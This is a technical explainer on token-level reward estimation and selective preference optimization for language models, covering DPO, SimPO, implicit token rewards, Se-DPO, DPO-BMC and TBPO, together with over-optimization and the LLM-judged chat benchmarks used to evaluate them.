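# Token-level reward estimation and selective preference optimization: how language models are trained on chosen tokens, and when this helps or hurts

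## How preference training treats the tokens of a response

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat assistant, after a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers use it to teach the model to give the kind of answer that people like better. The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels apply to whole responses and don't show which words made the rejected one worse, and the usual training methods apply the signal to every word of both responses.

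Selective methods estimate how much each part of a response matters to the preference. They then train on only some parts, or on all parts with unequal weights. The models trained in studies of these methods have at most 13 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything written so far (the context). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per token, which makes it possible to treat tokens separately.

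### From a preference to a loss

Training on pairs needs a rule that links the quality of responses to people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and the probability that a person picks the chosen response over the rejected one depends on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

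Here *w* stands for the winner and *l* for the loser. Equal rewards give the winner a 50 percent chance of being preferred, a reward lead of one gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two gives about 88 percent.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the language model (the policy) to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's.

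Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the pairs can train the policy directly. The best policy for the penalised objective has a known form: the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the extra term drops out. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises what remains, here split into tokens and written for one pair:

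$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\rho_t(y_w) - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\rho_t(y_l)\Big), \qquad \rho_t(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)$$

Here *c_t* is the context of token *t*, made up of the prompt *x* and the earlier tokens, written *y*_{<*t*} in later formulas. The token log-ratio, ρ, is positive when the policy gives a token more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) interpret ρ as a reward for the single token.

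A training step on this loss pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one. Apart from the sign, every push has the same coefficient, which is β times a factor between zero and one. This factor is computed for the whole pair and is larger the more the policy's log-ratios favour the wrong response. In the original DPO experiments, a version without it could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' summed log-ratios, so it can improve even while the chosen response becomes less probable.

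SimPO is the other loss on which several selective methods build. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and used the average log-probability of a response's tokens as its reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,a(y_w) - \beta\,a(y_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here *a*(*y*) is that average, β is a scale, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. The method was meant to fix a mismatch in DPO, which trains on log-ratios to a reference model even though the trained model generates text from its own probabilities alone. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ordered correctly by log-ratio, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability. Removing the division by length led to long, repetitive text and lowered a 7-billion-parameter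 Mistral model's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 21.5 to 11.9 percent, below the 15.1 percent that DPO reached.

### One wrong number

Suppose the chosen response is "The sum is 42, as required" and the rejected response is "The sum is 41, as required". If each word, number and comma counts as one token, both responses have seven tokens, though real tokenizers may split the text differently.

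Both responses begin with the tokens "The", "sum" and "is". Each of these tokens follows the same context in both responses, so its log-ratio is the same in both for any policy parameters. The DPO loss subtracts one response's log-ratios from the other's, so the terms for these three tokens cancel exactly, as do their gradients.

The responses differ at the fourth position. The context is still shared, and the loss contains β times the log-ratio of "42" minus β times the log-ratio of "41". Training therefore moves probability from the wrong number to the right one, which is the correction the label was meant to produce.

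The comma, "as" and "required" also match, but they follow "42" in one response and "41" in the other. With different contexts, their log-ratios can differ, and they no longer cancel. DPO raises the probability of a comma after "42" and lowers it after "41", although the comma is not an error in either response. This happens from the first training step. The policy still equals the reference model then, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, but the gradients on those last three tokens need not be zero.

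In this pair the damage is probably slight. The two contexts are nearly the same, so the opposite pushes on the model's shared parameters should largely offset each other. Longer responses that a model samples independently will often diverge within a few words, and after that point the pushes no longer cancel exactly. If a rejected answer of 300 tokens contains one false figure, the loss also pushes down the probabilities of the other 299 tokens, including the correct ones. Some of this should average out over a large dataset, because ordinary words appear in both chosen and rejected responses. Experiments are needed to measure how much remains.

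It is also not always obvious which tokens are irrelevant, because a token's importance depends on its context. "As required" is harmless after 42, but after 41 it asserts something false, and the model should arguably learn to avoid it there. A fixed list of unimportant words is therefore a crude guide at best.

In this example both responses have seven tokens, so the shared opening cancels in SimPO as it does in DPO. When the lengths differ, the opening words are weighted by β/|*y_w*| in the chosen response and β/|*y_l*| in the rejected one, so they don't fully cancel. SimPO then pushes the probability of the shared opening up when the chosen response is shorter and down when it is longer.

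### Token selection and token weighting

Both kinds of selective method put a number in front of each token's term. In DPO, the sum for a response becomes

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t\,\rho_t(y)$$

All-token training sets every *w* to one. Token selection sets each *w* to either one or zero, which keeps the token's term in the loss or removes it. Token weighting keeps all the terms but gives them unequal weights. In the example, a perfect selector would keep only "42" and "41", while a weighting method might give the numbers a weight of 2 and everything else 0.3. A token with zero weight stays in the text, and the model still conditions on it when computing the probabilities of later tokens.

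Tokens with equal weights can still have very different gradients. The log-probability of a token that already has 99 percent probability barely responds to a small change in the model's output scores, while that of an unlikely token responds strongly. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of each token's gradient in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using ten sampled sentences for each distribution. Most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones. Training on all tokens is therefore already uneven in its effect, and some of the tokens a selection rule discards may have had little influence anyway. *ConfPO* takes the long tail as a sign that tokens differ in their importance to the preference. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the measurement alone. Gradient size indicates how strongly a token would move the parameters, and an odd spelling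 can move them a lot even if it has nothing to do with why a person chose the answer.

Researchers had already trained models on chosen tokens in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from raw text. *Rho-1: Not All Tokens Are What You Need* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tracked the loss of individual tokens while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss fell notably for only 26 percent of tokens. It was low from the start for 51 percent, stayed high for 11 percent and rose for 12 percent.

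Their method first trains a scoring model on a small, curated corpus. (They call it a reference model, but it serves a different purpose from the frozen copy in DPO.) For each token, they subtract the scoring model's loss from the current model's loss. A large difference means that the current model predicts the token badly but a model trained on good data predicts it well, so the token is probably learnable. The training loss then covers only the 60 percent of tokens with the largest differences for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, and the top 70 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model, though both models still receive the full text as input. Compared with ordinary training on the same corpus, average accuracy on a set of mathematics and science tests was 16.5 points higher for the smaller model and 10.4 points higher for the larger one.

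Token selection alone doesn't explain those gains. The scoring model was trained on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics that the baseline was not trained on, and its choice of tokens could pass some of that knowledge to the trained model. When Lin and colleagues applied the method without such a corpus, using only its own data, the average improvement was at most 3.3 percent.

In pretraining, each token has its own loss, so removing one doesn't change the others' loss terms, whereas in DPO and SimPO the tokens share a single sigmoid. Removing some of them changes the gap between the two responses, and therefore how strongly training pushes on every remaining token.

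### Over-optimization and the KL budget

A policy can score higher on its training signal while its answers get worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimization as the regime in which true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases. Developers estimate the proxy reward from preference comparisons. The estimate is imperfect, so a policy optimized hard against it eventually exploits its errors.

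Gao and colleagues first measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, measured in KL divergence, the gold score first rose and then fell. This led to the idea of a KL budget, a limit on how far the policy may move. In DPO, β controls this budget, and a lower β lets the policy move further.

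DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and one other related loss with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With wide KL budgets, models performed best after a quarter of the training data, then declined. The smallest model over-optimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

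The largest useful KL budget depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of min{log *M*, *K*}, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget. By that formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40 percent, and a budget far above log *M* adds no further gain. Their experiments used explicit reward models with up to 4 billion parameters, so the formula applies to DPO only by analogy.

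The KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a change in how the model places commas uses up the KL budget just as a change in its arithmetic does. If all-token training uses part of the budget on words that don't affect quality, training on well-chosen tokens should reach the same quality with less divergence, or better quality with the same divergence. Yoon and colleagues make this argument for their own method. The argument holds only if the method selects the right tokens.

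### The three chat benchmarks

Most of the evidence on selective training comes from three tests of open-ended conversation, each judged by a language model. The set-ups below are the ones Meng and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
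| MT-Bench | 80 | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Grade from 1 to 10 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 covers everyday instructions, and long answers easily inflate its raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9 to 64.3 percent by telling it to be verbose instead of concise. To correct for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then recompute the win rate with the length term set to zero. After this correction, the same change in prompt raised the win rate only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

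*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 demanding and mostly technical prompts. They were filtered from 200,000 prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. The win rate is not corrected for length, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it favours longer answers.

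*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. MT-Bench is the weakest of the three benchmarks for comparing training methods. In the SimPO experiments on an instruction-tuned Mistral model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the starting model scored 6.2 and the best of nine methods scored 6.6.

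Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human voters more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But when they gave it two very similar answers and swapped the order, it kept its verdict in only 65 percent of cases. More recent results are mixed. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared benchmark rankings of 23 models with human votes on Chatbot Arena, adjusted for style. The correlation was 0.905 for Arena-Hard and 0.746 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues had reported 0.98 for that benchmark on an earlier set of models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found little bias towards long answers, but two judges that gave highly repeatable verdicts also had a severe bias towards answers in one position.

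A small lead on Arena-Hard could also be due to chance. If each of its 500 prompts counts as one independent win or loss, a win rate near 25 percent has a standard error of about two points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one training method beats another.

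## What the token scores of a preference-trained model measure

A model trained with DPO gives every token in a text a score equal to β times the token log-ratio. Some selective methods build directly on this score, including SePO, which uses it to choose the tokens on which another model trains. The score is usually called the implicit token reward, and it measures how much the token changed how good the whole response was likely to be, rather than the value of the token itself. A token that people care about can therefore score zero if it didn't change the likely quality of the response.

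### From the log-ratio to a change in outlook

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat writing a response as a series of decisions. The state *s_t* is the prompt plus the first *t* − 1 tokens of the response, and the decision is which token *y_t* to write next. Each token may earn a reward *r*(*s_t*, *y_t*), and adding it to the text gives the next state. The objective is to maximize the total reward over the response minus the usual KL penalty.

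Two quantities describe the future. The value *V*(*s*) is the reward still to come from a state, net of the KL penalty, if the model writes the rest in the best possible way. A complete response has a value of zero. The other quantity, *Q*, belongs to a state and a token together. It adds up what the token earns, β times the token's log-probability under the reference model, and the value of the state that follows:

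$$Q(s_t,y_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t) + V(s_{t+1})$$

The best policy gives more probability to tokens with a higher *Q*:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

Subtracting *V* makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β turns this into β log π\* = *Q* − *V*. Replacing *Q* with its definition and moving the reference term to the left leaves

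$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The left side is the token's score, and the right side is its reward plus the change the token causes in expected future value.

Over a whole response of *T* tokens, almost all the value terms disappear. Each state's value appears once with a plus sign, as the outlook after one token, and once with a minus sign, as the outlook before the next. Only the value of the prompt and the value of the complete response remain, and the latter is zero:

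$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,y_t) - V(s_1)$$

The chosen and rejected responses start from the same prompt, so *V*(*s*₁) cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. The derivation gives the separate terms a meaning but doesn't change training.

That meaning is exact only for the best policy under the reward in question. Rafailov and colleagues also show that any language model is the best policy for some token-level reward, so the scores always fit some reward function. Whether that function resembles what people wanted depends on the data and the training.

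### Paris or Rome

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. The reference model writes "Paris" or "Rome" with probability 0.5 each, and then always writes a full stop, which ends the response. Let β be 1. The full stop has a reward of 1 if the answer was "Paris", and all other rewards are 0.

The values are easiest to find by working backwards. The reward is certain once the answer is given, so the value is 1 after "Paris" and 0 after "Rome". Before the answer, the value is log(0.5*e*¹ + 0.5*e*⁰) = log 1.859 = 0.620. This is above the average reward of 0.5 because shifting the policy towards "Paris" can raise the expected reward by more than the KL penalty. The best policy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5*e*/1.859 = 0.731 and "Rome" a probability of 0.269.

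| Token | Reward earned | Value before | Value after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0 | 0.620 | 1 | +0.380 |
| "Rome" | 0 | 0.620 | 0 | −0.620 |
| Full stop after "Paris" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full stop after "Rome" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities give the same scores directly: log(0.731/0.5) = +0.380 and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.620. The full stop after "Paris" scores zero even though it receives the entire reward, because the reward was already certain when the model wrote it. The credit goes to "Paris", which determined the reward. This is desirable for training, since the full stop involved no choice.

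The scores also depend heavily on the reference model. If the reference model in the example already writes "Paris" 90 percent of the time, the starting value rises to 0.935. "Paris" then scores only +0.065 and "Rome" scores −0.935, although the reward and the answer's importance to the reader haven't changed. A score near zero can therefore mean that a token is irrelevant, or that it is essential but the reference model was already likely to write it. A method that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens will tend to skip the second kind, so it doesn't select the words that readers value most. Skipping them may still be sensible, because the model has little left to learn there.

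The sign of a score also does not separate good tokens from bad ones, so an ordinary word with a negative score in a good answer is not necessarily a mistake. If the reference model generates the text, the average score at any position equals −β times a KL divergence, so it is negative wherever the two models differ. If the reference model gives Paris and Rome equal odds, the average is 0.5 × 0.380 − 0.5 × 0.620 = −0.12. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the scores of chosen responses can fall during DPO training, even though DPO is supposed to favour those responses. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses similar to text the model would generate, so their scores should fall on average. In an experiment with Reddit summaries, the scores of chosen and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them widened.

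### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

If the reward in the example moves so that "Paris" earns 1 and the full stop earns 0, the value after "Paris" drops to 0 and the starting value stays at 0.620. "Paris" then scores 1 + 0 − 0.620 = +0.380 and the full stop scores 0, both as before. A reward of 5 on "Paris" and −4 on the full stop after it would also give the same policy and scores. People who compare whole responses reveal only differences between total rewards, so collecting more of these comparisons can't determine how a total is divided among the tokens.

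The general rule comes from reinforcement learning, where it goes by the name of potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for complete responses, and define

$$r'(s_t,y_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The added terms cancel along a response just as the values did, leaving only −Φ of the prompt, which both responses share. So *r* and *r*′ imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every such family of rewards has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref), which is the DPO score. This score is a convenient convention because the policy and reference model fully determine it. But the preference data provides no evidence that it matches the words a labeller had in mind.

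In long answers, token scores could easily differ from a person's judgement of where the errors are. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem commits to the wrong method in its second sentence and states a false result in its tenth. If the policy has learned to recognise the bad method, the expected reward falls sharply in the second sentence, and the false result scores close to zero because it was already expected. A person marking errors would probably underline the result. Or suppose an answer gives a wrong date and then corrects it. The score should fall at the date and recover at the correction, and the two changes may nearly cancel in the total. Training only on the date would penalise the error without rewarding the correction.

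### Checking the scores against known errors

The best-known evidence that the scores can reveal errors is an illustration with a single summary. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had named a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars in a job interview and was offered 38,000. The researchers put two errors into a correct summary of this post, changing the offer to 250,000 and the "entry level" position to a "management" one. Then they coloured each token by its score. Both false statements stood out, even though the second came after the first, and the other tokens kept similar scores in both versions.

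This is encouraging, because the model had seen only preferences between whole summaries. But the result is a coloured picture, with no count of how often the method finds errors or raises false alarms, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study. The edits were also crude. An offer of 250,000 is very unlikely after a request for 45,000, and the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens can change a lot for reasons unrelated to quality. A stricter test would include edits that are just as unlikely but harmless.

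The same work offers indirect evidence from beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. In theory, searching for probable text under a DPO policy is the same as searching for the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent on 256 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The scores seem to carry information about quality, along with errors that lead a wider search to choose worse summaries. But beam search can also help models without preference training, so some of the gain may not come from DPO.

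*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a less favourable example. It plots the token scores for a pair of answers to a simple request to arrange 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and give the first number. DPO gave nearly the same score to most tokens. It gave lower scores to a few wrong ones, such as "13" in the rejected answer, but the scores otherwise barely reflected the differences between the two answers.

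Near-uniform scores in the chosen answer are hard to interpret, because a correct token that the reference model expected should score close to zero. The complaint that DPO penalises wrong tokens too weakly is more serious. The paper's own method, DPO-BMC, gave higher scores to phrases such as "descending order" and penalised the incorrect tokens more clearly. On held-out pairs, it gave the chosen response the higher total score in 73.6 percent of cases, against 72.2 percent for DPO, and its average margin was 0.74, against 0.54. These figures are for whole responses, so the claim about individual tokens still rests on one pair.

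DPO-BMC changes both the data and the loss. GPT-4 rewrites the rejected response, altering only the undesirable parts and using the chosen response as a guide. The rewrite replaces the chosen response, so the two responses in the pair differ in a few places, like the answers "42" and "41" in the earlier example. The loss gives each differing token a weight of 1 + min(1/*p*, δ), where *p* is the probability the policy currently gives the token and δ caps 1/*p*. Shared tokens keep a weight of 1. With a cap of 3, which worked best, a differing token at 50 percent probability gets a weight of 3 and one at 10 percent gets a weight of 4.

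For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 16.0 percent with DPO and 22.4 percent with the full method. Using only the rewritten data gave 20.6 percent, and using only the weights, on the original data, gave 17.7 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rewritten pairs. When two responses differ mainly in the tokens that affect quality, even the ordinary loss concentrates on those tokens.

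Jiang and colleagues also found a pattern that fits the idea of a changing outlook. They grouped the wrong tokens in rejected responses into continuous spans and measured the probability the policy gave to the token at each position. The first token of a span typically had a low probability, but once it was written, the tokens after it had much higher ones. Although these are probabilities rather than log-ratios, the pattern suggests that the start of an error often determines the rest, and that it would be a mistake to treat every token in a wrong phrase as contributing equally to the error.

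### Scores that change during training

All scores start at zero and change during training, so a ranking of tokens depends on when someone computes it. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with preference labels from GPT-4, and tracked token scores in 200 samples across 15 checkpoints. The tokens with the largest absolute scores overlapped by only 56 percent between the early and late stages.

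The turnover was larger in a separate run that tracked the token weights learned by Zhao and colleagues' own method. Only 33.6 percent of the tokens that started in the top fifth were still there at the end, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. The rank correlation with the final weights started at 0.493 and rose gradually. Some instability is inevitable because the earliest scores are tiny and mostly noise. The researchers argue that immature scores also explain earlier reports of high scores on punctuation and line breaks, and that the problem should fade with training. Their measurements show that the ranking stabilizes, but not that it ends up favoring the tokens that matter to people.

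Se-DPO (Self-Evolving Token Credit for DPO) recomputes the weights at every training step. The argument for its weights starts from the assumption that each score equals a true token reward, *r\**, plus random error with variance σ². The aim is to make the weighted total as steady as possible while keeping a fixed amount of signal, which means minimising Σ *w*²σ² with Σ *w*|*r\**| held constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

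$$w_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

A token's weight should be proportional to its true reward and inversely proportional to its error variance. Neither quantity is observable, so Zhao and colleagues replace the true reward with the size of the current score, and the error variance with the reference model's entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are. Entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the variance of the scores across the later checkpoints. But that variance measures how much a score moved during training, and a score that didn't move can still reward the wrong thing.

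Dividing one stand-in by the other gives extreme weights where entropy is near zero, so a small neural network with 16 hidden units learns to compute the weight from the two inputs. The weights are then rescaled to average one within each response. For roughly the first 4 percent of training, all weights stay at one to let some signal build up. After that, the policy and the small network learn together from the same preference loss. This design risks a feedback loop, because a large score can lead to a large weight, which pushes the token harder and makes its score even larger.

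The paper compares Se-DPO with DPO and with a version that computes the weights at the end of the warm-up and then freezes them. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, labelled the training pairs. The AlpacaEval figures are raw win rates.

| Labels | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | DPO | 41.7 | 30.4 | 8.0 |
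| PairRM | Frozen weights | 42.3 | 31.2 | 8.0 |
| PairRM | Se-DPO | 47.2 | 42.6 | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| ArmoRM | Frozen weights | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| ArmoRM | Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks are large. With ArmoRM labels, answers on AlpacaEval became about a fifth longer, but the length-controlled win rate still rose from 38.2 to 47.4 percent. MT-Bench scores fell by as much as 1.3 points, a big change on a test where methods usually differ by a few tenths. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this trade-off, but they trace the low average with PairRM labels to reasoning (4.5), coding (4.6) and mathematics (3.9), while the same model scored 9.6 on writing.

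The frozen version did little better than DPO, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weights must change along with the policy. The comparison is not quite fair, because they froze the weights after 4 percent of training, when the scores had barely formed. Weights from a fully trained model would have been a stronger baseline.

The length of the warm-up also made a surprising difference. On Arena-Hard, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 28.8 percent with the default warm-up, 22.1 with none, and 22.8 with one that lasted a fifth of training. Of these three settings, only the default beat DPO, which scored 23.2.

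### How well the scores carry over to new text

A scorer is most useful if it works on text it didn't see in training. Two studies tested this for whole responses by comparing the implicit reward, which is the sum of the token scores, with an explicit reward model. The explicit model starts from the same language model but converts the network's internal representation of the finished text into a single number. Both studies measured accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward.

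*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit and explicit rewards using Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In their main experiments, the researchers trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The two rewards performed about equally on the held-out pairs, where the explicit reward did better in 52 percent of comparisons. On the other datasets, it did better in more than 90 percent. Across five settings with changed data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3 percent on average and by 7 percent at most. The implicit reward also did worse when the researchers changed only the prompts or only the model that wrote the responses.

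A few percentage points of accuracy can matter when the reward model is used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new responses from Gemma 2B and trained Gemma on them with DPO, for two rounds. Gemma's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1 percent after ordinary DPO. It rose to 11.1 percent with the implicit reward and 13.9 percent with the explicit reward.

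In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the gap. They worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of another response, holding the internal representations fixed to simplify the algebra. In an explicit reward model, the other response's reward rises if its representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. These representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should also gain reward.

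For the implicit reward, the actual tokens matter as well. The change in reward is a sum over every pair of positions in the two texts, and each pair has a coefficient that depends on the tokens there. The coefficient is positive if the tokens match and likely negative if they differ but each would be plausible in the other's place, since raising the probability of one token leaves less for its alternatives. Raising the reward of one good answer can therefore lower the reward of another that has the same meaning in different words.

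The failure is provable in the simplest case, where every response is a single token and the test responses use tokens that never appeared in training. The gap between two such tokens stays constant throughout training, so the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad.

Razin and colleagues confirmed the effect with longer responses. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards were both perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 percent of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit reward score paraphrases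 of the preferred answers below paraphrases of the rejected ones.

The task was artificial, with only eight responses. A more realistic experiment used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The implicit rewards again generalized less well than explicit reward models to the new wording. They were also consistently less accurate on the original UltraFeedback test set, where Lin and colleagues had found no clear difference. But they did as well as explicit models or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics and code.

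An implicit reward model can recognise good answers without being able to write them, so having to do both does not seem to explain the implicit reward's weaknesses. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3 percent accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0 percent, but did not produce a single valid route.

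None of these experiments checks the scores of individual tokens. Errors in those scores may cancel when summed, so they may be larger than the totals suggest. Still, a reward that falls when a response is paraphrased must give some credit to particular words rather than to their meaning. A method that selects tokens by this score is likely to have the same problem, especially when it scores responses from another model.

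### Modelling a preference at every token

If preferences between whole responses can't determine token-level rewards, one option is to add an assumption that does. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the Bradley-Terry model applies at each position, so the probability that the chosen response's token at step *t* is preferred to the rejected response's token depends on the gap between their scores. The paper's method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), still trains on ordinary preference pairs and needs no token labels.

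The difficulty is that the two tokens usually follow different text. If the chosen response is already better by position 20, a comparison at position 20 mixes the quality of the token with the quality of everything before it. In DPO the value terms cancel over the whole response, but in a comparison at one position they remain. TBPO therefore adds an estimate of each state's value, here β*b*. With the logistic form of the loss, and up to a constant factor, the objective is

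$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\rho_t(y_w)-\beta\rho_t(y_l)+\beta b(s_t^w)-\beta b(s_t^l)\Big)$$

where ρ is the token log-ratio, *T* is the length of the shorter response, and the superscripts mark the chosen and rejected texts. If the chosen text is already ahead, the *b* terms account for part of the gap and the update to the token is smaller. DPO applies one sigmoid to the total for the pair, whereas TBPO applies one at each position, so tokens that are already well separated get a weaker push than those that are not.

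The method has two versions. TBPO-Q learns *b* with a small network on top of the language model's last layer. TBPO-A scores tokens by their advantage (how much better a token is than the average choice in that state) and estimates the correction from the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. In the experiments, both versions replace the logistic loss with a more adjustable family of losses.

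Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises their loss is the best policy at every position. The proof resolves the ambiguity only by assuming the token-level preference model. This is a strong assumption because the preference model pairs tokens by position, although the twentieth words of two independently written answers have no special relation. It also multiplies the probabilities at each position to get the probability that one partial response beats another. Two identical three-token openings would therefore each have a one-in-eight chance of beating the other, where a true preference probability would be one half. Nguyen and colleagues describe the objective as a surrogate and accept that better local decisions are not always enough.

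TBPO did well in the paper's tests as a training method. On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral 7B averaged 59.3 percent after DPO and 61.0 after TBPO-Q. Llama 3 8B went from 66.2 to 70.5 with TBPO-A. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral gained 4.5 points with TBPO-Q and Llama gained 5.0 with TBPO-A. On 200 prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue dataset, both versions had higher length-controlled win rates than the other methods and wrote shorter answers.

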